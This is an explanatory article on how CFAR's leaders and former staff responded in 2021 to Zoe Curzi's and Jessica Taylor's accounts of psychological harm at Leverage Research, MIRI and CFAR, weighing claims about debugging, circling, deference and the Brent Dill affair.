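# How CFAR's leaders answered the 2021 accounts of Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR

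## The organisations and the two accounts published in October 2021

In October 2021 two women published accounts of psychological harm in a small network of nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Zoe Curzi wrote about her time at Leverage Research. A few days later Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Both accounts led to long discussions on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Current and former CFAR staff, including its president, Anna Salamon, replied there and often disagreed with one another.

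### Three organisations and one social circle

CFAR is a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to CFAR's *Mission* page. Salamon succeeded Galef as president in 2016, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry. A workshop lasts four and a half days, with about 25 guests and a dozen or so staff and volunteers. By Salamon's count in *What’s going on at CFAR?* (2025), about 1,900 people have attended a programme of at least that length. In the LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), Duncan Sabien, who ran the workshops for part of this period, listed six full-time colleagues when he arrived in October 2015 and nine people, three of them part-time, when he left in October 2018. CFAR was close to dormant when the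 two accounts came out. When it announced new workshops in 2025, it spoke of about five years of "hibernation".

MIRI, also in Berkeley, is older and larger. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the aim of speeding up the development of AI. It later turned to the danger that AI more capable than people might wipe out humanity. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that underlies LessWrong's culture. Nate Soares was its executive director in 2021. When Taylor worked there, its research was mathematical. She describes the task as producing a formal theory of values, decisions and knowledge before the rest of the world could build human-level AI. CFAR began as a spin-off of MIRI and later recruited for it.

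Leverage Research began in 2011 under Geoff Anders, who still led it in 2021. In 2019 Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a new staff member who helped with its external communications, described the original project as an experimental research community with little central management that studied psychology, sociology and how to improve the world. That project disbanded in 2019, and a smaller institute kept the name. A few weeks before Curzi's essay, an anonymous author with friends in the group gave a harsher description in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021). According to this author, perhaps half the members lived in a Leverage-run apartment building near Lake Merritt in Oakland, and staff on the payroll had regular sessions with a "trainer" who both judged their job performance and acted as their therapist. The group's stated goal, in this account, was to gain enough power to take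 over American or world government and run it better. The author knew former members who felt severely harmed and others who thought the experiment deeply worthwhile.

All three drew on the rationalists, as LessWrong's readers call themselves, and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Leverage ran some of the first effective altruism conferences, in 2013 and 2014. People in these scenes shared houses and went to each other's events, and several worked for more than one of the organisations.

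They also shared some practices, which come up often in the accounts and the replies. Debugging is a conversation in which one person helps another find and change the causes of an unwanted habit, feeling or belief. Circling is a group practice in which people talk about what they feel towards one another in the moment. In goal factoring, a CFAR technique, a person lists what they hope to get from a plan, looks for other ways to get each part, and then reconsiders the plan. Someone who wants to go to medical school, for example, might list income, respect and the chance to help people. "AI timelines" are estimates of how soon AI will be able to match or surpass people, and a person with short timelines expects this soon.

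### Curzi's account of Leverage

According to the EA Forum's bibliography on Leverage, Curzi published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on Medium on 13 October 2021. Comments on it appeared on LessWrong the same day. Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) goes through Curzi's essay point by point, and brought much of its content into the argument about CFAR. This section describes Curzi's essay as Taylor quotes and paraphrases it.

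Within a few months of Curzi's joining, the supervisor who had recruited her told her that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. She wrote that the plan for saving the world depended on "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks". They were to do this through debugging, in which trainers did deep psychological work on people they also lived with, made funding decisions about or relied on for friendship. Sometimes two people debugged each other as equals, but mostly people debugged those below them in the hierarchy, and juniors never debugged their superiors.

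Some members came to fear that other people could plant harmful things in their minds, and they talked about this in terms of demons. In Taylor's milder version of the idea, people absorb habits from one another without noticing, and some of that influence is deliberate and some of it does harm. Taylor reads Curzi as complaining that the group came to treat such things as far more real than anyone had grounds to believe. Curzi also described a colleague's psychotic break, absurdly full calendars, shifting standards, a fear of ostracism, and a growing distance from family and old friends.

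*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post, reported an agreement that barred members from publishing almost anything, and a stern reprimand for someone who started a personal blog on unrelated topics. A commenter under the post quoted Curzi's statement that Anders had everyone who left sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage.

After leaving, Curzi had many trauma symptoms of the kind former cult members report. She wrote that Leverage had been very good at convincing her that she was wrong and that her feelings did not matter, and that she needed years to trust her own judgment again. Like Taylor after her, she also wrote that she had grown through the experience.

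In the LessWrong thread on Curzi's essay, one person who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 said that they knew much of it to be true and that the rest was consistent with what they knew. They remembered 80-hour weeks and a dogmatic belief that people can change their own natures almost without limit, but had not encountered a non-disclosure agreement or talk of demons. Their visit was short and came several years before the events that Taylor compares with her own and dates to 2017–2019, so their account supports Curzi's description of the general atmosphere but has little bearing on Curzi's most serious claims.

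### Taylor's post about MIRI and CFAR

Taylor's post was on LessWrong by 17 October. Curzi's essay had made her less afraid to speak. A comment on the essay also prompted her. The commenter had written that established rationalist communities have excellent norms which prevent this sort of thing, and Taylor thought that was definitely false.

She had joined MIRI in 2015 after a master's degree at Stanford, turning down a better-paid job at Google because she thought the problem MIRI worked on mattered more. She liked the work, at least at first, and still counts some of it among her best. People around her already worried aloud that MIRI was a "cult", but this did not bother her much at the time.

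By Taylor's account, things changed in 2017. At a conference early that year, another attendee remarked that a "short timelines bug" was going around, with a prominent researcher persuading people that human-level AI would arrive within five to fifteen years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner, she writes, and MIRI became very secretive. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, since someone with a secret project might then have to admit to having one. An executive would put people with related projects in touch. Taylor doubted that human-level AI was so close. People tried hard to persuade her that it was, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about the question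 among rationalists would bring AI sooner.

In October 2017 she had a psychotic break involving psychedelics, which she had taken as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world, and for days she did not move because she feared harming the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. She suggests, almost in passing, that it was unsurprising she came to believe she could destroy the world by subtle movements of her mind, after over a year among people who encouraged her to take seriously that a blog post could destroy it. This seems plausible as an explanation of what her delusions were about, but it is much harder to check whether it explains why she became psychotic, because the job,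 the drugs and a very intense set of friendships all fell in the same period.

Besides her own crisis, Taylor counted at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had gone into psychiatric institutions. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had done shorter-term work with it. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events but worked for neither organisation, became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. She also mentioned two suicides in the wider Berkeley rationalist community. She granted that such cases are hard to attribute to MIRI or CFAR, because Leverage had a fairly clear boundary, whereas CFAR ran events for shifting sets of guests, and many of the important conversations included people who worked for neither MIRI nor CFAR.

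In the rest of the post, Taylor goes through Curzi's points and considers whether MIRI or CFAR had a counterpart to each. She thought several matched closely. MIRI had its own plan for saving the world, and several people told her that there would have been no real chance of saving it without Yudkowsky. When she asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, the instructor said yes. Debugging was also hierarchical. Salamon did a lot of it, and Taylor quotes the blogger Ben Hoffman's complaint that every conversation with Salamon turned into a debugging session. Taylor had also heard second-hand that arguments over staff conflicts at CFAR got mixed up with debugging, so the person helping might start with a conclusion already in mind.

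In one story, a collaborator of Taylor's had been criticising the judgment of various leaders, and Salamon objected that this was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood her to mean that people who no longer agreed on a leader would lose the will to act, which struck Taylor as cultish. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, since the criticism produced downvotes but never upvotes.

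On other points the match was poor, and Leverage sometimes came off better. MIRI put less time pressure on its staff than Leverage did. Nobody pressed Taylor to sign a non-disclosure agreement, although MIRI had pressed people to sign one years earlier during a legal dispute. Leverage's members could discuss strange ideas about mental influence openly, whereas around MIRI and CFAR, she writes, people who raised them were told they were crazy, struggled on alone and ended up in hospital. She concluded that Leverage coped better if the psychosis there had put nobody in a psychiatric hospital or jail, but she did not settle whether it had.

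The visitor from 2014 would not have accepted the parallel either. This visitor scored organisations on how far they could distort a person's sense of reality, and gave Leverage about 9 and every other organisation, including MIRI and CFAR, no more than about 7.

Taylor wrote that she preferred not to dwell on which organisation was worse. She cautioned against blame, because many people, including her, had contributed and kept quiet, and she asked readers not to scapegoat anyone. She also disliked "cult" as the main charge, because it implies that an ordinary company could not do so much harm. She thought ordinary corporations often did such damage, including symptoms of complex post-traumatic stress, and she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

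The first big reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger outside CFAR. He argued that most, perhaps all, of the people who had broken down had belonged to dissident circles hostile to MIRI and CFAR, that Taylor had been in one of these circles, and that she had left this out. He conceded that he lacked hard evidence for all of it. Readers sided with him heavily. Taylor wrote in her follow-up that December, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), that her post had stood above 200 points before his comment and had since fallen to 61, while his comment had 382.

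Taylor also edited the post as answers came in, so the version now online includes some of CFAR's side. In one added note, Salamon clarifies that becoming like Elon Musk was some people's plan, and that people who did not change themselves were usually accepted. In another, Sabien estimates that CFAR had little to do with a monastery that Taylor had said shared members with CFAR.

### The people who replied for and about CFAR

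Five people with CFAR jobs behind them matter most in what followed. None of them spoke for CFAR as a body.

- Anna Salamon, co-founder and president, had worked on AI risk since 2008, first with MIRI. She welcomed Taylor's post.
- Duncan Sabien worked at CFAR full-time from October 2015 to October 2018, and for two of those years was curriculum director and head of workshops.
- Eli Tyre worked there from 2016 to 2020, on research and special projects, and was still somewhat involved in 2021.
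- Adam Scholl, an instructor who also handled special projects, was on the staff by October 2018. CFAR now lists both him and Tyre as alumni.
- Davis Kingsley has been involved since early 2014, in operations, finance, curriculum and teaching. He was full-time from 2014 until some point in 2016.

Salamon, Sabien and Tyre were all at CFAR in 2017, Taylor's worst year, but Kingsley had already left his full-time post, which matters for weighing what they said. Their relations with CFAR also differed. In a comment on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, Salamon described a recent gathering where current and former staff tried to name as much as they could of what had happened at CFAR, especially anything that people seemed to have kept out of sight, knowingly or not. She called it healing. Sabien replied that he had been invited but declined because he could not make himself believe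 that he would be welcome or safe there.

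## Salamon's endorsement of Taylor's post and her colleagues' objections

Davis Kingsley changed his mind about Leverage when he read Curzi's essay. He had earlier called the level of criticism Leverage received "a bit bizarre", since many rationalist and effective altruist groups were secretive, hoped to save the world and ran projects that looked crazy to intelligent outsiders. On the day the essay came out, he added a note saying that its contents were very concerning and very unlike anything he had met in other such organisations. Taylor said nearly the opposite a few days later. Kingsley's note counts against her comparison, though he had left his full-time job at CFAR before the period she describes.

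Leverage responded to Curzi's essay with a letter that offered to repay former staff for therapy and named intermediaries for people who did not trust Leverage enough to contact it directly. Salamon and Tyre were two of the four intermediaries, according to a timeline that one participant posted in *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. The same participant had sent Salamon a few anonymised lines about a friendship that collapsed over the fear of catching harmful "objects" from other people's minds.

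### A public conversation with Geoff Anders

On 23 October Salamon talked with Anders on his channel on the streaming site Twitch. Most of the video was lost, but the audio survived, and *Transcript for Geoff Anders and Anna Salamon’s Oct. 23 conversation* (2021) appeared on LessWrong two weeks later. Curzi's essay had prompted the conversation, but much of the discussion was about why CFAR and Leverage had drifted apart.

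Salamon recalled that relations were warmest after about 60 people from CFAR, MIRI, Leverage and effective altruism spent a week together in a Leverage house in 2013. Leverage was then unusually keen on joint projects. Her "jerk story" about the later years was that Anders wanted to build something powerful that he could control. She thought he had lost interest in her and turned to CFAR's junior staff, because he could dominate them intellectually and they would follow him.

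Anders asked how she would tell this apart from ordinary conversations in which both sides learn something. He also asked how it fitted with his early attempts to merge Leverage with other groups and to become MIRI's research director. She answered that he had been different then, and that she had changed in a similar way. Anders said he had lost interest in CFAR as it did less research.

This bears only indirectly on Curzi's most serious claims, and one reader complained that it gave context without addressing the core issues. When viewers asked about the reported demon seances, another viewer replied that CFAR and Leverage had mostly stopped dealing with each other by then. If so, CFAR's leaders knew little firsthand about Leverage's last two years, which mattered most for the comparison Salamon had endorsed a few days earlier.

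### "The OP speaks for me"

Taylor had sent Salamon a draft of her post. When Taylor published it, Salamon commented, "The OP speaks for me" (OP means "original post"). Salamon was speaking for herself and not for CFAR, but she was its president, and the post drew a direct parallel with Leverage.

Tyre replied that her comment seemed "extremely misleading", because she had told him something different in private. They had discussed the same comparison before the post came out, and Salamon had suggested that both places had run "narrative pyramid schemes", which had sped up and then gone bankrupt at about the same time. She explained to Anders that in such a scheme, people work for a group because they believe its story about the future, and this works only as long as the story keeps drawing in more believers. Tyre thought the comparison might be partly right, but he had insisted that what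 happened at MIRI and CFAR was much less harmful than what Curzi described.

They had then tested one parallel in detail by comparing how often superiors debugged subordinates and how oppressive it was. By Tyre's account, Salamon agreed that CFAR was an order of magnitude better on this, and generally agreed that other specific harms were also much greater at Leverage. Tyre also cited a colleague who had gone through the comparison with her point by point. He later corrected this to say that they had covered only five of many points, and that she had agreed Leverage was broadly worse on those five.

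Tyre worried that readers who took Salamon at her word would be about as alarmed by CFAR as by Leverage, which he thought was wrong. He asked her to say plainly that Leverage had been worse.

His own comment first said "an order of magnitude worse". He later changed this to "substantially worse", because a factor of ten means little unless one says what it measures. He still stood by the original phrase for some things, writing that Leverage had at least ten times as many hours of superiors debugging subordinates. The practice took up much of a person's day there, he wrote, while at CFAR it happened sometimes and was not central to the work. The worst case he knew of at CFAR was also less harmful than what Curzi reported.

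But he now allowed for exceptions. He said MIRI's story about the world was more urgent than Leverage's, because MIRI's staff expected powerful AI soon. He thought the overall pressure around the two might have been similar, but said he was not close enough to either to be confident. This concession is significant because much of Taylor's account is about pressure at MIRI, while Tyre's strongest evidence is about debugging at CFAR.

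### Scholl's list and Salamon's corrections

Scholl was also frustrated. He took "The OP speaks for me" to imply that the central analogy was sound, and he listed several ways in which he thought it was not. Salamon apologised and agreed that her comment was leading many people to false views, which she should correct, although she feared that doing so would obscure something else she cared about. She then answered him point by point.

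Scholl wrote that, as far as he knew, no leader of MIRI or CFAR had ever slept with a subordinate, and Salamon agreed. Another commenter objected that CFAR's structure was too unclear to say easily who counted as a subordinate, and that CFAR also presided over a community of workshop alumni who had no formal position. Scholl accepted that lines of management had often been vague, but he doubted that this mattered because he could not think of even a borderline case. The nearest he could think of was that staff sometimes invited their partners to attend or volunteer at workshops, which he thought carried some risk.

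Scholl also wrote that neither organisation made staff sign agreements not to speak badly of it, and that in his experience CFAR staff criticised CFAR far more than they praised it. Salamon again agreed that the difference was large, writing that Leverage did a lot to control how its people talked about it, while CFAR did less than most organisations. Taylor, however, says in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of the two organisations, and that worries about publicity kept much of the discussion of possible corruption off the internet. Both accounts may be right, since Scholl was describing his time at CFAR and Taylor mainly her time at MIRI.

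Scholl and Salamon disagreed most about debugging. As Scholl understood it, about three people over the years had held jobs involving a kind of debugging that Salamon now regretted. He thought most staff had never experienced it. He wrote that colleagues rarely debugged each other, and that when they did, it was voluntary and fairly even-handed. He guessed that she had debugged him about three times for every two he had debugged her. Salamon said that his account understated both how many people it had happened to and how bad it sometimes was. She said the early years had been worse than he supposed, and she could think of cases of real scarring beyond the three people she had been counting. She still thought that it involved fewer hours than at Leverage, and that most CFAR staff, especially in recent years, had suffered little or none of it. Scholl's ratio comes from his own dealings with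 Salamon, so it is weak evidence about the years before he arrived or about people with less standing.

The last item on his list was the great effort CFAR had put into teaching its techniques, and talking about the risk of human extinction, without hurting people. The training for workshop mentors included lengthy advice on avoiding psychological harm. Scholl admitted that such harm had sometimes happened, and said this was why the training stressed avoiding it so heavily. If CFAR closed, he would most fear losing its skill at preventing harm. Salamon agreed that the effort had produced real skill and good habits.

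Another commenter, who knew Salamon well, endorsed Scholl's list but had not shared his frustration because they had automatically filled in the missing caveats. Most readers did not know her well enough to do that.

### Three comparisons that measure different things

In these replies Salamon compared CFAR with Leverage in three ways, each involving a factor of ten:

- Suppose a random secular American, or a random LessWrong reader, watched the life of a random member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018–2019 and that of a random employee of MIRI or CFAR. Salamon guessed that they would be at least ten times more horrified by life at Leverage.
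- In CFAR's early years, the damage from debugging per member of staff was maybe about a tenth of her best guess for the parts of Leverage near Curzi in 2018–2019.
- CFAR for most of the previous ten years, and the average workplace too, did more than a tenth as much damage to most employees' "basic human capacities" as Leverage did in 2018–2019.

Salamon's guesses about horror and debugging are about different things, and she did not claim that Leverage was ten times worse. The guess about horror concerns how things look from outside. Someone could accept it and still think that Leverage did only three times as much harm, since onlookers react to what is visibly strange and miss damage that nobody talks about. The guess about debugging does concern harm, but only one kind, and it compares CFAR's early years with one part of Leverage near its end. It is also a per-person figure, and Leverage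 had many more people, as Salamon pointed out, so the gap in total harm would be wider.

Her claim about human capacities is the broadest, though "more than a tenth" is only a lower limit and is compatible with a half. It also explains why she had endorsed Taylor's post. She could not bring herself to say in her own voice that Leverage was an order of magnitude worse, because she thought that many ordinary places degrade people through deception and manipulation. In her view, children start school wanting to learn and leave it afraid of getting things wrong. Many teenagers can think about philosophy and the state of the world, but by 30 or 40 most of them no longer let themselves do so outside their profession. New staff at CFAR, Google or the US Food and Drug Administration expect their colleagues to be attempting something real, and some come to feel that everyone is only keeping up a shared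 pretence. On this view, Taylor's post was right that the trouble was widespread, whether or not Leverage was worse.

A commenter called these claims extreme and unsupported, and questioned how Salamon could know what the average workplace was like after spending more than ten years mostly among people connected with CFAR. In the commenter's experience, normal workplaces were pretty much fine. Salamon had also suggested that working-class people keep more of their ability to talk openly, which the commenter found hard to square with their generally worse working conditions, since those should do more damage. The commenter added that someone in her position would be tempted to believe that whatever had gone wrong at CFAR was common everywhere.

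Others defended her, mostly with anecdotes. One described friends who had become rich, probably through cryptocurrency, and whose conversation had become duller and more self-absorbed. Another cited two books on the harm done by white-collar work, *Moral Mazes* and *Bullshit Jobs*.

Salamon had called her thoughts "scratchwork" and said she might be choosing examples to fit her view and mistaking natural ageing for damage. Part of her evidence was that several former Leverage people she had talked to that week seemed to have "intact souls". If she judged them correctly, Leverage did less harm than people feared. That would make CFAR's harm look larger relative to Leverage's, but it is not evidence that CFAR, or an ordinary office, harms anyone. Her claim about debugging at CFAR deserves more weight, because she was there and was admitting something that reflected badly on her own organisation.

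She also said that she had heard the worst descriptions of Leverage in 2018–2019 only after writing "The OP speaks for me". This explains some of the difference between that comment and her corrections, but not all of it, because according to Tyre she already thought Leverage was much worse before Taylor's post came out.

### The argument over Brent Dill

Scholl's defence led to a separate argument because he cited CFAR's statement on Brent Dill as evidence that CFAR was honest about its mistakes. Dill was a former CFAR volunteer and contractor whose abusive conduct was the subject of a community-wide discussion in September 2018. CFAR published brief statements at the time and a much fuller account, with Scholl as lead author, in March 2019. Scholl wrote that he and Salamon had spent hundreds of hours on the affair, and had tried so hard not to protect CFAR's reputation that the result made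 CFAR look more culpable than it was.

A commenter remembered this very differently from Scholl. CFAR had seemed to them to reveal as little as it could get away with, and to say more and take a harsher line on Dill only as public pressure grew. Someone else then pointed out that the commenter was probably talking about the September 2018 statements and Scholl about the March 2019 account.

Scholl said the criticism saddened him. He and Salamon had spent tens of hours, and probably more than a hundred, looking for ways their own thinking might be biased. They had also shown drafts to friends likely to object to anything evasive. He still thought they had described events about as accurately and neutrally as they could.

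One reader accepted that the March account was candid and written in good faith, but objected that it had taken six months. The reader argued that people at CFAR must already have known much of its contents in September, including Dill's past work for CFAR, his friendships with current staff and events at a summer programme called ESPR. Leaving these out of the first statements, in the reader's view, made CFAR's mistakes look milder than they were. The reader had urged CFAR's leaders at the time to say more, and had written to them again when their 2019 progress report did not mention Dill. CFAR then added a sentence saying that it had reformed its policies on hiring, admissions and conduct. The reader wanted to know what had changed, and suggested that outsiders check the changes.

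Scholl's defence of the March account does not resolve this. However scrupulous he and Salamon were that winter, readers in September lacked the facts to judge CFAR's part in the affair.

Commenters on Curzi's essay also discussed whether CFAR had known about the abuse. One wrote that CFAR's people had noticed bad things happening and let them continue. Salamon replied that she should have been much quicker to understand the situation with Dill, but that she had never regarded abuse as acceptable. She said she did not think she had the eye or the skill to be one of the main people protecting victims, and that nobody she knew of was putting in the work needed to protect a community of many hundreds. A former employee, who was at CFAR from 2015 to 2018, restated its official position that its leaders had not known of the abuse and acted quickly once they did. This person had contributed to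 the March account and so was hardly neutral, but also pointed out that the account admits serious failures, including that CFAR should have noticed signs earlier.

### Attention and scapegoating

Some readers objected that Taylor's post drew attention away from Leverage when much about it was still unclear. One thought the post relied on Curzi's essay for credibility but missed her point. This reader wrote that Curzi had complained that Leverage treated her colleague's psychotic break as an achievement, and that Taylor had responded by saying she had had one too.

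The distraction mattered because so few former members were talking. One participant in the thread on Curzi's essay noted that almost nobody else who had been deeply affected had come forward there. A group of effective altruists had decided to give Curzi $15,000 and set aside another $85,000 for similar accounts, because some former members feared that speaking would hurt their finances or reputation. Several were afraid to say good things about Leverage as well as bad.

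Salamon described the same fear in her talk with Anders. She called Leverage the community's official target for deciding "whether we're supposed to ostracize this month". Anders said that new Leverage staff had faced hostility as soon as they joined. Salamon replied that she knew, and that she had held back true and favourable things about Leverage for fear that people would be angry with her. Her worry gives some support to Taylor's request that readers not scapegoat anyone. It is also a reason to be cautious about her corrections, since colleagues were publicly pressing her to say that Leverage was worse. But according to Tyre, she had already told him privately that Leverage was worse, when that pressure was much weaker.

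## The anonymous staff allegations and what CFAR staff accepted or denied

Taylor had worked at MIRI and knew CFAR mainly through its events and the people around it. A commenter called PhoenixFriend made more detailed allegations about CFAR's workplace in a long list under Taylor's post. The comment was later deleted and survives only in the passages that others quoted in their replies.

PhoenixFriend claimed to be "a CFAR employee commenting anonymously to avoid retribution". One person who had worked at CFAR for most of the previous five years found the list so wrong that they doubted a current employee had written it, and asked PhoenixFriend to prove their identity to a trusted third party. Some readers assumed PhoenixFriend meant a former employee, partly because CFAR had so few staff left that a current one could hardly have stayed anonymous. Another reader thought this interpretation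 was too strained and suspected PhoenixFriend of deliberately misleading people. Salamon was fairly sure she knew who PhoenixFriend was. She would not name the person, but she apologised for their bad experiences at CFAR and took the comment as a sincere description of those experiences. PhoenixFriend therefore very likely had real experience of CFAR, whether or not they still worked there.

Nobody publicly established when PhoenixFriend was at CFAR, so the people who answered may have been describing a different period. Sabien arrived in late 2015 and Tyre in 2016, and Scholl said he was not around before 2015. Kingsley had been there since 2014, and still taught at most of the main workshops after leaving his full-time post. Of those who answered, only Salamon could speak about CFAR's first two years from experience.

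### Debugging

PhoenixFriend wrote that debugging by Salamon and other leaders was "nigh unavoidable and asymmetric", in that leaders could get out of it but ordinary staff almost never could. According to PhoenixFriend, Salamon had sometimes described her method as "implanting an engine of desperation" in people, and it had obvious ill effects, although some people seemed to find a deeper motivation.

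Kingsley said he had seen little debugging among the staff and had mostly avoided it. He thought it was right that there was so little, because being debugged by colleagues seemed weird to him. Tyre called the allegation false, or at least far too general. He said he could easily turn Salamon down and had sought out most of his debugging conversations himself. He guessed that about once every four months he had a deep conversation with her or she taught him a mental technique, and he said he sometimes debugged her.

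Tyre did concede that the debugger's role could carry a lot of power when one person already had more status. He said that early on he had been too willing to defer to Salamon, and might make big changes to his plans at her suggestion without really understanding why. He thought this was bad but did not think it had harmed him much. He also knew of colleagues whose sessions with her had been "somewhat more fraught" than his own.

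The allegation did not surprise Sabien, and he did not dismiss it, though it went further than anything he had experienced. He recalled fewer than five sessions with less senior colleagues in three years and said he had not been the one pushing for any of them.

Salamon conceded the most, writing that there had been "serious problems". She could think of at least three people who had had a lot of debugging "sort of forced" on them, because it was visibly an expected part of their job or their check-in meetings. She counted it as forced even though they had not clearly complained, and she was unsure about a fair number of other people. She regretted it and said the harm was predictable, since ethical guidelines for therapists had long warned about it. In future she meant to avoid any arrangement in which people extensively debugged those they had direct power over.

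Salamon told Scholl about a more serious case, in which an early, peripheral staff member had left CFAR for a mental institution. She wrote that workplace stress of some sort had definitely contributed, and that the way debugging and trials worked plausibly had too. The person also had a pre-existing condition that they had not told CFAR about. She thought CFAR would have handled the situation better in later years. She added that there were other cases she thought would cause the average person some horror or indignation.

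Salamon linked the worse early years to CFAR being more centred on her then. She said a new executive director had helped "quite a bit", and that by 2021 the staff worked under a structure with few differences in power. But she warned that she might be wrong about how much had happened and when, because people in power easily underestimate how bad it is to lack it. She offered to give the email addresses of past and present staff to anyone trustworthy who wanted to survey them anonymously and publish the results. Such a survey would have been much better evidence than the replies, because Tyre and Kingsley were describing sessions they could refuse, and the three people Salamon had in mind did not identify themselves in the discussion.

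She was sure she had never talked of "implanting an engine of desperation", and Tyre had not heard the phrase either. He did remember that for a time she was interested in "quiet desperation" as a state to think and act from. She confirmed this and said she had meant getting in touch with a feeling people already had. PhoenixFriend may have been misremembering her interest in quiet desperation.

PhoenixFriend also argued that CFAR's debugging resembled Leverage's because it used goal factoring, which drew on Connection Theory, Anders's theory of psychology. Salamon disagreed. She had taught an early form of goal factoring, called "use fungibility", in 2012, before Anders did any teaching for CFAR. He then developed the technique and taught it at many workshops, she thought in 2013 and 2014. Sabien first said that goal factoring bore no resemblance to Leverage's methods, then changed this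 to "little resemblance". Another commenter, who had attended a workshop where Anders taught goal factoring, said that people using it work alone on what they want in one area of life, while in Connection Theory a facilitator tries to catalogue all of a person's values over several sessions totalling more than ten hours. The techniques share some history, but this is little evidence of whether CFAR pressed its staff to be debugged.

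### Circling and mental privacy

The complaint about circling held up better. PhoenixFriend wrote that CFAR required staff to attend. The practice was meant for equals, PhoenixFriend argued, and it changed when junior staff had to be emotionally vulnerable in front of bosses who perhaps did not have their best interests at heart.

Sabien said this was close to his own experience. The staff had built up enough trust to talk safely about very intimate things. Then several new people joined without any orientation, and CFAR expected everyone to stay as open as before. He boycotted the sessions for several months, until someone told him he had to come back because it was part of the job. He disputed only PhoenixFriend's claim that the whole point of circling is to make people vulnerable, but agreed that it often has that effect.

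Salamon did not remember all the details and thought Sabien's description was probably more accurate than hers would be. She understood circling as a way to bring the unspoken part of a conversation into the open so that everyone can look at it together. She volunteered that it had been another mistake to use circling at AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops where some guests hoped to get jobs. She wrote that something "pretty powerfully bad" sometimes happens when people open up this way while believing they must please someone with power over them. She still thought circling at AIRCS had had huge upsides.

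With the forced debugging too, the trouble came from combining something like therapy with authority over a person's job. Sabien's boycott shows that even someone senior could refuse only up to a point.

PhoenixFriend claimed more broadly that all this made it hard for rank-and-file staff to keep "the privacy and integrity" of their minds. Sabien thought this had "the ring of truth". Salamon guessed, without much confidence, that some people had experienced it and most had not. She thought CFAR invaded its staff's mental privacy considerably more than a standard workplace. She also thought it had probably done less damage to the integrity of their minds than many mainstream workplaces do, but much more than it should have.

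Tyre called the term "rank-and-file" misleading to the point of dishonesty. He wrote that CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 people, and that someone who led one project would take instructions on the next. Sabien agreed that CFAR had no such class of employee for much of his time there. But he recalled that the periods with the greatest differences in power were roughly those with a lot of circling and intense one-to-one conversations. PhoenixFriend's description could therefore still be accurate for some years, even if CFAR had a flat structure in others.

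### Deference to Salamon

According to PhoenixFriend, people at CFAR thought Salamon's critical thinking was so sharp that anyone who disagreed with her felt strong social pressure to give way. Sabien had not felt this pressure, but he had noticed that new classes and ideas tended to flourish if they interested Salamon, while people whose ideas bored her could still pursue them, but more or less alone. This annoyed him, but he did not blame her, because he had several times seen her try hard to stop people from anchoring on her reactions.

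Salamon was harder on herself. She agreed that the deference had happened and was a problem, and described how she thought she had caused it. She would keep her opinion to herself, listen carefully to the other person's view, and then offer bits of evidence that refuted some of their assumptions. She would listen to their revised view and repeat the process, without ever showing her own reasoning. Eventually they deferred to her, "which on some level was what I wanted". She thought things were much healthier by 2021, partly because she now let people see what she believed and why, but she had not checked this much with others.

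One commenter suggested that Sabien might have felt less social pressure than PhoenixFriend did. That fits Sabien's remark that his position was fairly secure.

PhoenixFriend also wrote that leaders could decline to use double crux, a CFAR technique for resolving disagreements, while junior staff who declined looked intellectually dishonest. Sabien found this believable. He had sometimes felt that people used the technique when it suited them, and he remembered frustrating arguments in which it took over an hour to establish, for example, that someone's written agreement to turn up was relevant. But he would not have ranked this problem among the ten worst things about CFAR. Salamon guessed that such asymmetries existed and mattered, though no more than in most organisations, which she said was not the right standard. Kingsley had almost the opposite complaint, that staff should have used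 double crux far more, because major disagreements about strategy went unresolved.

### "Narrativemancy", outsiders and parties

PhoenixFriend alleged that leaders practised "narrativemancy". According to PhoenixFriend, they cast colleagues as characters in a fairy tale or myth and used the plot to predict how relationships would turn out, which directed blame at people.

Sabien said this read as outright false to him, like something from a tabloid. The nearest thing he could think of was some theorising by co-founder Valentine Smith, in scattered talks that left him mostly nonplussed. He had never heard anyone tell such a story about him or around him. He said it might have happened at another time or among other people, and would have been very bad if it had. Kingsley had come across the word "narrativemancy" but did not think CFAR had taught it or used it as an explicit technique, and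 he recalled that the term had somewhat negative connotations.

Salamon thought the allegation was mostly or almost entirely false as a description of CFAR in general. But she could think of at least one "over-the-top (but sincere)" conversation involving PhoenixFriend that more or less fitted it, along with some repeated conflicts. PhoenixFriend probably mistook their own experience for common practice.

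Sabien, Salamon and Kingsley did not support the claim that staff grew alienated from family and friends and looked down on outsiders. Sabien said it matched his experience "zero percent", and that his outside friendships had grown stronger. Salamon said she had kept in close touch with people elsewhere, and Kingsley said he spent most of his free time with people from other groups. But Sabien recognised the belief that CFAR and MIRI were the only places really trying to work things out, and it had bothered him. One colleague told him that Bay Area rationalists held a startling share of the world's ability to get things done, perhaps 1% or 10%. Salamon also saw some truth in this complaint, and traced it mostly to her own view of MIRI.

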